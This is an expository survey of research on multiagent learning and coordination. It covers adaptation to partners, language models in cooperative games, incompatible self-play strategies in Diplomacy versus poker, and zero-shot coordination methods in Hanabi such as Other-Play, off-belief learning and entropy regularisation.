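Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, prove that their learner eventually finds the best response to an opponent with a limited memory if no move is irreversible, so that the learner can always return to any earlier situation. They add that a learner may also get a fresh start by meeting similar opponents one after another. For example, an auctioneer who misjudges the bidders in one sale can do better in the next.

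There is some evidence that people are forgiving in this sense. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2012) uses a policy called Semi-Grim to explain when laboratory subjects start to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player following it is most likely to cooperate after both players have cooperated and least likely after both have defected. If only one defected, the chance is in between, so one defection need not end cooperation for good. Agents also have time to learn with simulated partners in Overcooked, and *CooT* (2025) reports an agent whose scores rose over its first 15 games with each new partner.

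How readily a partner forgives matters as much as whether it forgives at all. Suppose a partner has defected and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning to cooperation after each round in which the learner cooperates. The learner would have to cooperate for about 1,000 rounds, earning 0 instead of 1 in nearly all of them, to discover that this partner is not a permanent defector. How long the learner should keep cooperating depends on how common such partners are, which it cannot find out from playing this one.

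Powers and Shoham also consider a weaker standard, under which a learner only has to match the best average payoff still available after any opening moves. This removes the counterexample, but only because a learner that has provoked grim trigger into permanent punishment now passes by earning 1, the best average it can still get.

The reply is reasonable for most everyday dealings, where people give each other second chances. It is weaker where a single act can end a relationship, as when a Diplomacy player betrays an ally. Adapting also requires some knowledge of what partners are like, so an adaptive player still depends on the population it meets. But it needs to know much less about that population than a player with a fixed policy does.

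### Whether language models adapt within a game

Language models can use everything that has happened in a conversation or game so far, so in principle they could adapt to a partner on the spot. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models did respond to their partners, but often badly.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, all of them lose their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

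Each model played with five scripted partners and was not told that they were scripted. If the partners never contribute, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it by themselves. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing. If they always contribute 2, the model should contribute its 20 units when p is above 1/2 and nothing when p is below 1/2. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the equal share was a best response. In the 500 games where the partners always contributed 0 or always 4, no model played the best response.

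That count is a little strict, because a player who doesn't know its partners may sensibly contribute at first. The researchers therefore also counted what the models contributed after the outcome was settled.

| Model | Units wasted beside partners who gave 0 | Units wasted beside partners who gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
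| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three of the models thus detected when the outcome was already decided. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best response with generous partners, contributing only 4.5 units in total. But hardly any of the models adjusted their contributions to the size of the risk. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and risk explained at most 5%. For a perfect responder, risk would explain half.

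The instructions may account for part of this. They stated that the group "must" reach the target but gave no goal for the individual player, so a model that kept contributing may have been following the instructions as it interpreted them. The models also had to add up the pool themselves, and some may have miscounted. The models were ones a company might run in large numbers, not the strongest available.

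When Huynh and colleagues mixed the models, one player's unexpected choice in the last round could make the whole group miss its target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in every round until the last, when it contributed nothing. Groups of five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players and one Qwen3-235B player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups never missed it. The other players could not have predicted the last round from Qwen3-235B's earlier contributions. They could have protected themselves only by contributing extra beforehand, as groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to do.

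*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) switched the opponent from one classical strategy to another partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The language models detected the change and adjusted their play, but they adapted less well than people did.

Conversation also tests adaptation, because people who talk about the same things repeatedly develop shorthand. In a reference game, one player describes a picture and the other has to pick it out. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found that pairs of people began with about five conversational turns per picture and needed only about two by the middle of the game. Pairs of models took about two turns throughout, which left them little room to improve on this measure. They kept the count low by describing each picture exhaustively instead of developing shorthand with their partner. The models succeeded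 in 95% of rounds, compared with nearly 100% for people.

Models can learn to adapt better to a partner. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained a model to adjust its descriptions based on its previous exchanges with the same person. Over a game with human listeners, the model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter and its success rate rose by 16%. With abstract shapes, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster than they did to a model that didn't adapt.

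## Do separate self-play runs end in compatible strategies?

Having many equilibria does no harm if training always ends in the same one, or in compatible ones. The evidence from large games is mixed. Separate self-play runs produce incompatible strategies in seven-player Diplomacy, but a program that learned by self-play beat professionals at six-player poker.

### How DORA learns without human games

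In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play no-press Diplomacy entirely through self-play. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a single turn, and earlier agents had relied on human games to narrow the choice. DORA instead uses two neural networks, a value network that estimates each player's final score from a position and a proposal network that generates sets of orders worth considering.

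In each position of a training game, the program goes through these steps:

1. It samples 250 sets of orders for each player from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely.
2. It treats the turn as a small game among these candidates. The payoff of each combination is the value network's estimate of the position that would follow.
3. It approximates an equilibrium of this small game with regret matching, a rule that favours options in proportion to how much more they would have earned so far.
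4. It plays the equilibrium, apart from an occasional random choice among the candidates.
5. It trains the value network to predict the equilibrium's payoffs, and the proposal network to suggest the orders that the equilibrium uses.

Bakhtin and colleagues call this deep Nash value iteration. They prove that an exact version, which uses no neural networks and considers every legal set of orders, reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they have no such proof for seven players.

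The proposal network can miss a good move. In one game against a human, the program played France and had an army deep in Austrian territory. Austria had over 4 million legal sets of orders, and exactly two of them would dislodge the army. Human players soon found them, but an early version of the program had not considered either.

DORA therefore also searches for new orders by taking a set already in the equilibrium, picking a random place on the map, and giving new random orders to the player's units around it. During training it tries 1,000 variants at a time, adds the best one if it improves on the current equilibrium, and recomputes the equilibrium. In the two-player version of the game, this step raised the agent's Elo rating by 96 points. Choosing entirely random orders raised it by only 29, because a small change to a good plan is much more likely to be good than a random plan.

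### Strong against people, weak against a specialist

Five players ranked between 1st and 29th on a popular Diplomacy site played 26 official games against DORA in the two-player variant, France against Austria. They could practise against the program as much as they liked. DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It often chooses at random between several sets of orders, and the correction removes the difference between how the chosen orders did and how its average choice would have done. DORA won all 13 games as Austria. It averaged 66% after the correction as France, which wins only about a third of games between evenly matched agents.

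An exact equilibrium policy would average at least 50% over the two sides against any opponent. DORA falls far short of that. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent that started from DORA's own networks and learned only to beat DORA. It won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for new orders during play. Unlike any human opponent, this agent could consult DORA's move probabilities throughout its training. Even so, a program can beat the best people at a two-player zero-sum game and still be far from unbeatable.

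### Seven players and the lone seat

In the seven-player game, 50 candidates per player make about 780 billion combinations of orders per turn, so DORA estimates payoffs from samples. To compare agents, Bakhtin and colleagues gave one agent a single seat and filled the other six with copies of another. If the two agents were equally good, the single agent would average 14.3%.

Two of the other agents, DipNet and SearchBot, were older. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds search to a model of human play. The third, here called the human-start agent, began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. During training, it still drew its candidate orders from the original human-based network.

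| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

If one agent were simply better than another, it would score above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, against six copies of the other, and the other would score below 14.3% with the roles reversed. SearchBot and DipNet fit this pattern: SearchBot scores 49.4% against six copies of DipNet, and DipNet scores 0.8% against six copies of SearchBot. DORA and the human-start agent each score only about 2% or 3% against six copies of the other, so neither can be the better player in general.

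Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA with a different random seed. A single agent from the first run scored 7.5% against six agents from the second, and a single agent from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. Neither run used human data, so human data can't explain why their strategies were incompatible.

In Diplomacy, separate self-play runs are likely to produce incompatible strategies because support counts only if it matches the other unit's move exactly. Two allies who want to attack a neighbour must agree on which of them moves, which supports, and which province they attack. Several plans may work equally well, but an agent that has learned one plan wastes its orders among players who have learned another.

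The agent that fills most of the seats therefore sets the convention. A single DORA among SearchBots scores 11.0% while the SearchBots average 14.8%, which makes DORA look slightly weaker. A single SearchBot among DORAs scores 1.1% while the DORAs average 16.5%, which makes DORA look much stronger, with 15 times the score. A developer could support either conclusion about DORA by choosing the seating.

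Skill still helps an agent that plays alone among agents of another type. DORA scores 22.8% among DipNets because DipNet is weak enough for DORA's skill to make up for its unfamiliar conventions. The human-start agent, which is more skilled than SearchBot and plays in a similar style, scores 36.3% among SearchBots.

Further training can affect these two advantages differently. An agent trained from scratch without the search for new orders scored 3.5% among SearchBots, and a short period of extra training with the search raised this to 8.0%. So its low score was partly due to a lack of skill, and the same may be true of DORA's. More self-play lowered the human-start agent's score among SearchBots from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could also change the source of its candidate orders, the agent scored only 18.6% after 300,000 updates. Self-play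 presumably made the agent better at playing with copies of itself but made its play less human-like.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe the results as the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy. The runs did learn incompatible strategies, but it is less certain that these were equilibria, because the method is not guaranteed to reach one with seven players and even its two-player agent was highly exploitable. Two runs are also too few to show how many incompatible ways of playing there are. Still, the low scores are equally bad for a developer whose agent has to play with strangers, whether or not the strategies are exact equilibria.

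### Pluribus and six-player poker

In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They aimed to beat professionals in practice rather than reach a particular kind of equilibrium, because they did not expect equilibrium theory to guarantee the program's success. They illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly, so players who each work out an equilibrium separately are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

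Pluribus first computes a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, through self-play with counterfactual regret minimisation and no human data. In each round of training, the program plays out a hand, then calculates how much more or less one player would have earned by choosing differently at each decision. It keeps a running total of these differences for each choice, and choices with higher totals become more likely. To make the game manageable, it considers at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treats similar hands as identical. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

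During play, Pluribus uses the blueprint in the first betting round and usually searches for a better strategy after that. It looks a limited distance ahead and assumes that each player may then continue in any of four ways: with the blueprint, or with a version of it that folds more, calls more or raises more. The search rates a strategy poorly if it works against only one of these. Pluribus also plans what it would do with every hand it could be holding before it plays its actual hand, so its bets reveal less about that hand.

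Brown and Sandholm tested one copy of Pluribus against five professionals, and five copies against one professional. In the first test, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Its opponents came from a group of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the second test, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

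The first result is less certain than the second. It passes the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used, but a two-sided 95% interval would barely include zero. Still, Pluribus came out ahead both as the outsider and as the majority, as one would expect from a difference in skill alone. The copies did not collude, since Pluribus never adapts to its opponents and has no information about who they are.

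### Games that are nearly sums of two-player games

MacQueen and Wright propose an explanation for the difference. Some games with many players break up into two-player games, one for each pair. In these polymatrix games, each player chooses one policy, uses it in all of their pair games, and receives the sum of the payoffs. A polymatrix game is constant-sum if all players' payoffs always add up to the same total. One can then rewrite it so that each pair game is constant-sum too.

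In such a game, opponents gain nothing by coordinating against one player, because the harm each one does doesn't depend on what the others do. If a policy is also part of an equilibrium in every pair game, the minimax guarantee holds against each opponent separately, and so against all of them together.

Both conditions are necessary. The three-player game described earlier is exactly a sum of constant-sum pair games, and it has an equilibrium in which A and B attack each other while C relaxes. But A and B could each gain 1 in their pair games with C by attacking C, so the overall equilibrium is not an equilibrium of those pair games. If both attack C, C loses 2.

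Most real games meet these conditions only approximately, so MacQueen and Wright use two numbers:

- δ is the largest difference between any player's payoff in the real game and in the constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates it.
- γ is the most that any player could gain in any pair game by changing policy, when all of them are following what they learned in self-play.

With n players, a policy from self-play then has a vulnerability of at most

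(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

In other words, with new players it can lose at most twice the approximation error δ, plus γ for each of the other players. In the three-player example, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the bound is 2, which is exactly what C loses.

The approximation only has to be good for strategies that players use. In another of their examples, one player holds a bad card and two hold good cards. If the player with the bad card stays in, they lose 1 if either of the others stays in and win 1 if both fold. If this payoff were a sum of pair payoffs, the payoff when both stay plus the payoff when both fold would equal the sum of the payoffs in the two mixed cases. But the first sum is −1 + 1 = 0 and the second is −1 − 1 = −2, so the game is not polymatrix. Folding a good card is a mistake, though, and if nobody does it, the game splits exactly into pair games. MacQueen and Wright prove a version of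 the bound that depends only on strategies learned by self-play and covers only opponents who also learned that way.

They conjecture that Texas hold'em is safe for self-play because good players, human or not, stay in a part of the game that is close to a sum of pair games. Hold'em is too large to check, so they tested three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. They trained 900 strategies from random starting points, in 30 batches of 30. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound on vulnerability of about 0.026. Actual vulnerability to other strategies in the same batch was usually less than half that. The runs also came close to equilibrium, although earlier work had suggested that this kind of self-play would not in three-player Leduc.

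This is direct evidence that separate runs can end in compatible strategies in a small poker game. It doesn't show that very different strategies would be compatible, because the runs differed only moderately. The most dissimilar pair in each batch scored between 0.21 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 means identical play and 1 means no overlap in how hands turned out.

The result also doesn't cover the search that Pluribus does during play. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, examined how such searches affect a strategy in small poker games. With two players, a suitable search can never make the strategy easier to exploit. With three, a change that leaves the searching player no worse off may move a point from one opponent to another, which can create a new opportunity to exploit someone. They measured the most that any one player could gain by deviating. Searches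 that weight the possible hands as Pluribus does raised this amount by more than 0.02 antes in 2% of cases in three-player Leduc. In Kuhn poker, which is even smaller, they did so in 20% of cases with three players and 36% with six. Li and Huang's safety check rejected all the harmful changes and accepted 87% of all changes in Leduc, but only 43% in three-player Kuhn. Pluribus had no such check, so its success in practice doesn't prove that searching with six players is safe.

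### Tiny Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright also tested a game in which they expected self-play to fail. In their version of Tiny Hanabi, the dealer picks hand A or B with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. That player sends one of two signals, and the other two players must each name the hand. All three score 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise.

Of 30 self-play runs, some settled on one code for the hands and the rest on the opposite one. Between runs with opposite codes, the worst-case vulnerability was about 1, the whole score. (In the full game of Hanabi, agents from separate runs have the same kind of trouble.)

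The measured γ was close to 0 and δ was 0.5, so the bound was also about 1. The best approximation found was a game that gives each player a score of 0.5 whatever happens. No approximation could do better, because the three players' scores add up to 3 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, while an approximation must have the same total in both cases. That total must differ from either 3 or 0 by at least 1.5, or 0.5 per player.

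The same argument applies to any common-payoff game. When δ is calculated over all strategies, it is at least half the difference between the best and worst scores, so the bound never rules out losing that entire difference.

### Predicting whether a new game resembles poker or Diplomacy

When δ is calculated over all strategies, it depends only on the rules and payoffs, so a developer could in principle find it before training anything. MacQueen and Wright give a method for finding the smallest possible δ, but it has to consider every combination of complete policies, which is impossible for a game as large as Diplomacy. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys methods that build up a collection of policies by repeatedly training best responses, and it lists polymatrix models of many-player games as a direction for future research.

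A rougher test uses the same arithmetic as the bad-card example. A developer could take positions from ordinary games, change one player's move, then another's, then both, and check whether the effect of both changes on a third player equals the sum of the separate effects. In Diplomacy it often doesn't. An attack on a defended province fails without support, and support alone does nothing, but together they take the province. Joint effects exist in poker too, since a bluff against two opponents works only if both fold. So the developer would need to measure how large these joint effects are among sensible moves, not just whether they occur. The variation in the players' total payoff also matters, because a large variation makes δ large.

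A small δ is not enough without a small γ, and estimating γ requires some idea of how trained agents will play. But a large δ doesn't prove that separate runs will end in incompatible strategies. Suppose the two-symbol game gave each player a reward of 1 only if both sent 0. Then δ would still be 0.5, but agents trained by self-play would normally learn to send 0 every time, so agents from separate runs would work together.

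The most informative test before an expensive training run is therefore to train several agents with different random seeds on a smaller version of the game, then, for each pair, seat one copy of each agent among copies of the other. If the lone agent usually scores below an equal share whichever run it comes from, the game resembles Diplomacy. If lone agents score about the same as the majority, or one run does better in both seatings, the game looks more like poker. For common-payoff games, the developer can compare cross-play scores with self-play scores instead. The smaller version must keep the features that require coordination, such as support in Diplomacy, or the test may miss the problem.

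Strategies from compatible runs may still do badly with other players. Ge and colleagues built a game with a single equilibrium, and every variant of self-play they tried ended at the same strategy. That strategy lost on average against a fixed population they chose, while a method that learned from the population found a different strategy.

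## Can agents trained apart arrive at the same convention?

Agents trained in separate self-play runs can each learn an excellent way to play and still fail when paired with each other. Research on zero-shot coordination tries to solve this problem. Several designers agree on a training method, each trains agents separately, and the agents then play together without having practised together. This is about as close as researchers have come to testing whether players can select an equilibrium by reasoning alone, because the method may use a game's rules and payoffs but no shared history or culture. The main test games give all players the same payoff, so no designer has a reason to insist on a particular convention.

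### Self-play agents in Hanabi

In 2020, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) was one of the best self-play methods for Hanabi. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports results for 12 SAD agents, trained using four slightly different network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with each other.

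The agents had learned private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Some pairs of self-play runs do better. The researchers also tested a published self-play agent, chosen for its cross-play score, and it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its self-play score was 23.99, almost the same as that of the agents that collapsed, so a designer can't tell from self-play scores which agents will play well with partners they didn't train with.

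### The lever game

Other-Play is a training method that stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices. In the standard example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9.

In one coordination game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine. But nothing in the rules distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so agents from two separate training runs choose the same one only one time in nine and average 0.11. Two strangers can both identify the tenth lever because its value is different, so if they both reason this way, they always get 0.9.

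Other-Play reaches this answer as follows:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of renaming moves, observations and situations that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the reorderings of the nine equal levers.
2. In every training game, the program picks a symmetry at random for each agent and renames what that agent sees and does. What one agent knows as lever 3 may be lever 7 to its partner.
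3. The program adjusts the policy to raise the average score over all these renamings.

Write J for the score of a pair of policies and φ for a randomly drawn symmetry. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)). Suppose both players pull the odd lever with probability p and one of the others the rest of the time. Under Other-Play, this earns

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

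The result is 1/9 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1, and never exceeds 0.9 in between. Other-Play would favour the odd lever even if it paid only 0.12.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 possible renamings, but the numbers can't be swapped because a 1 has to come before a 2. If an agent tries to use "blue" to mean "play your first card" while training renames the colours, its partner sees a different colour in most games, so the code never becomes useful.

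The researchers also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. This encourages agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

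Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points with almost no loss in self-play. Card prediction alone did slightly better, although nobody had designed it to make agents compatible.

Renaming the colours only removes private codes that treat the colours differently, so some codes survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well after renaming. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with each other, and poor coordination came mostly from agents with more elaborate networks.

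### Ties that symmetry does not break

The original argument for Other-Play was that if both designers use it, neither can do better by switching methods, and no other shared method would give them a higher score. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is not true in general. The argument assumes that only one policy has the highest average score, but several incompatible policies may tie for it.

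Proving this required defining what it means for designers to share no labels. In the resulting label-free coordination game, each designer receives a copy of the same game with the names of the players, moves, observations and situations shuffled. Each designer trains a complete team on that copy and keeps only the agent for their own assigned role. The kept agents then play the original game together, and all the designers receive the team's score.

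Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. In round 1 they can only guess, so they average 0. If they don't match, they guess again in round 2. If they match, they can be certain of scoring 1 in round 2 by both repeating their choice or both switching. They match in round 1 half the time, so a pair that always repeats after a match averages 0.5 over the whole game, as does a pair that always switches.

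Both rules treat the two levers alike, so renaming the levers eliminates neither. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they fail to match in round 2 whenever they matched in round 1, and their average score is −0.5. Some runs of Other-Play learned one rule and some learned the other. If the rules are equally common, randomly paired agents average 0, no better than guessing in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this may explain much of the 8-point gap between self-play and cross-play scores that remained when SAD used Other-Play in Hanabi.

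Designers could agree in advance on how to break ties. In Treutlein and colleagues' version, a neural network with a fixed random seed assigns a number to every possible course of play. Each designer trains up to 32 policies with Other-Play and keeps the one with the highest average number. The researchers prove that an ideal version of this method is optimal in the label-free game, and that no designer gains by abandoning it if the others keep using it. The method came close to the best possible score in two small test games.

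Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless reject it as a solution to zero-shot coordination, because a shared list of random numbers is another arbitrary convention. A preference for simple rules would be less arbitrary, and might justify "repeat what worked" in the lever game. Other games have no natural tie-breaker. In their second example, one player has an extra task in a third round. This makes the players distinguishable, so Other-Play learns that one particular player should switch levers after a failed first round, though nothing about the extra task makes either player the obvious one to switch. They would prefer both players to guess again, but that scores less in the label-free game, so an optimal method for that game never learns it.

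They therefore propose that designers should be free to share general ideas but not code, settings or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Their proposal moves the problem of equilibrium selection from choosing a policy to deciding what counts as a natural idea.

Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. These are obvious in Hanabi, but finding them all in an arbitrary game is as hard as deciding whether two large networks have the same structure, and no one knows a fast general method for doing that.

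### Reading past moves literally

A convention works because players draw conclusions from the fact that their partner chose a particular move. In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), the designer controls these conclusions directly:

1. The designer picks a fixed reference policy, normally one that chooses moves at random.
2. At each turn, the agent estimates the hidden cards as if the reference policy had chosen all past moves.
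3. The agent then looks for the move with the best expected score, on the assumption that everyone will follow the newly learned policy from now on.
4. The finished policy can serve as the reference policy for the next level, and the process repeats.

Suppose a partner points out that a card is green. A random player would have been just as likely to give that hint whether or not the card was playable, so the agent concludes only that the card is green. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to use the facts well from then on.

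Hu and colleagues prove that in turn-based games of limited length, each reference policy leads to exactly one new policy. The new policy chooses move a with a probability proportional to

e^(Q(a)/T),

where Q(a) is the expected score after a under the assumptions in steps 2 and 3, and T is a small positive number that sets how much the agent randomises. One can see why the result is unique by working backwards. On the last turn, the reference policy determines what the agent believes about the hidden cards, so it also determines the value of each move. This settles how the agent plays the last turn, which settles the value of each move on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Equally good moves get equal probability, so no ties are left for chance to decide.

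The level 1 policy, which starts from random play, averaged 20.92 in Hanabi, so players can earn more than four fifths of the maximum score without any conventions. At level 2, the agent assumes that its partner has been following the level 1 policy. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason not to make it. By level 4, agents averaged 24.10 with copies of themselves and 23.76 with agents from other training runs.

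The higher-level agents do use conventions, but separate runs derive the same ones. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure how much the agents rely on them. Each time an agent plays a card, they calculate the exact probability that the play will fail, given the hints so far and the cards in view, and compare this with how often such plays fail. Level 1 agents fail 1.57 percentage points less often than the literal information predicts, and level 5 agents 21.68 points less often. Just after a colour hint, the level 5 margin is 40 points, compared with 12 after a number hint, so these agents evidently treat colour hints as a signal to play. Part of the margin can arise without a convention, since a partner who hints only at playable cards also makes plays safer than the literal information suggests.

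The method excludes some possible solutions in exchange for uniqueness. A level 1 agent wrongly interprets its partner's moves as random, so its policy need not be an equilibrium. Hu and colleagues prove only that if further levels stop changing the policy, the final one is approximately an equilibrium. Off-belief learning also rules out messages that have no literal meaning and don't directly affect payoffs. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) points out that this is a handicap in a hint-and-guess game where players can coordinate only through such messages. In the earlier example of a sender with two meaningless symbols, an off-belief learner would ignore the symbol and guess.

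### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning is an older idea from the study of how people play games. A level 1 player chooses the best response to a random player, a level 2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. This resembles off-belief learning, except that the level 1 player also expects its partner to keep playing at random, which makes hints pointless. K-level reasoning scores only about 4 in Hanabi, compared with 20.92 for off-belief learning.

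In principle, the random player at the bottom of the hierarchy determines every level above it, so separate runs should agree, but the outcome depends heavily on how the designer trains the levels. An early attempt at such a hierarchy in the Other-Play project never averaged more than 2.5 in cross-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) reached 17.17 at level 5 when they trained the levels one after another, and 22.14 when they trained all five at once. They also trained another agent alongside the hierarchy as a best response to all its levels, and it reached 23.29.

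When Cui and colleagues trained the levels in turn, each level learned the quirks of the finished agent below it. Their level 5 agents scored an average of 22.77 with the level 4 agents they had trained with, but only 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. When all the levels trained together, the agent below kept changing, so its quirks were less useful to learn, and the two averages were 23.47 and 23.16.

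### Rewarding randomness

The simplest remedy may be to raise the entropy bonus, a setting that most self-play programs already have and that designers normally keep small. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that raising it can make separate runs agree. (A Dec-POMDP is a common-payoff game in which each player sees only part of the situation.) They explain the effect with a game in which both players receive the score in the table.

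| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play settle on either A or B and score 2. Agents from different runs, when paired with each other, disagree half the time and average 0, whereas choosing C always scores 1.

With a large bonus, neither player can commit to A or B. Suppose the partner chooses A with probability q, B with probability q and C otherwise. Then A and B each earn 2q − 2q + (1 − 2q) = 1 − 2q on average, while C earns 1. The agents in every run therefore learn to choose C slightly more often than A or B. After training, the designer removes the randomness by making the agents always take their most likely move, so agents from all runs choose C.

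Forkel and colleagues prove that every common-payoff game has a finite threshold for the bonus, above which learning leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable options alike, and the designer doesn't need to know the symmetries. The proof assumes that the program stores a separate set of probabilities for every possible history of the game and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered the noisy steps that real programs take, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew it. They still believe the claim is true.

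The Hanabi programs used neural networks and noisy steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the effect was still large. The low bonus was 0.01, and the high bonus was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
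| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. The two-player score of 24.45 also beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a variant of off-belief learning. Each average comes from only four or five runs, but differences of 20 points are far too large to be noise. They suggest that a default setting, rather than self-play itself, caused some of self-play's known failures in Hanabi.

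The method doesn't work in every game. Forkel and colleagues show why with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to say which it is. Alice can send Bob the signal "on" or "off" without losing points, give up 3 points to show him the pet, or quit and collect 1 point for the team. Bob earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one, and he can also quit for 1 point. Agents trained by self-play learn a code for the signals and score 10, but pairing agents from two runs with opposite codes scores −10. Without a code, the best plan is to show the pet, which scores 7, and a high enough bonus leads every run to it.

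If the penalty for showing the pet is 8 points instead, showing it still scores 2, which beats quitting. But the agents have to discover this while the bonus makes them randomise. If Bob always names a pet, showing him the pet beats quitting only if he then names the right one more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% when the penalty is 3. A bonus large enough to prevent codes also makes Bob too unreliable, so Alice learns to quit.

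Yokai, a cooperative card game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, gave a similar result. Separate runs became compatible only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play. In Overcooked, however, cross-play scores sometimes kept improving as the bonus rose to 0.5, while earlier work had used at most 0.1.

### Different implementations of one method

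Most of these experiments compare runs of a single program with different random seeds. Separate companies would each write their own program and decide many details that a published description leaves open. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such details matter for Other-Play. They made 22 versions of an Other-Play program for Yokai, varying details such as the network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule, and ran each with eight seeds to get 176 policies.

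The researchers discarded 11 versions whose agents averaged less than 5 points with their own copies. Among the remaining 11, agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17). Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94), so the differences between versions had no measurable effect on these scores.

Designers can check self-play scores before their agents play with anyone else, which makes discarding half the versions less of a problem. But Wolski and colleagues point out that they tested only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm, because the training was expensive. One team also produced all 22 versions, so the test didn't include designers who interpreted the description of Other-Play differently.

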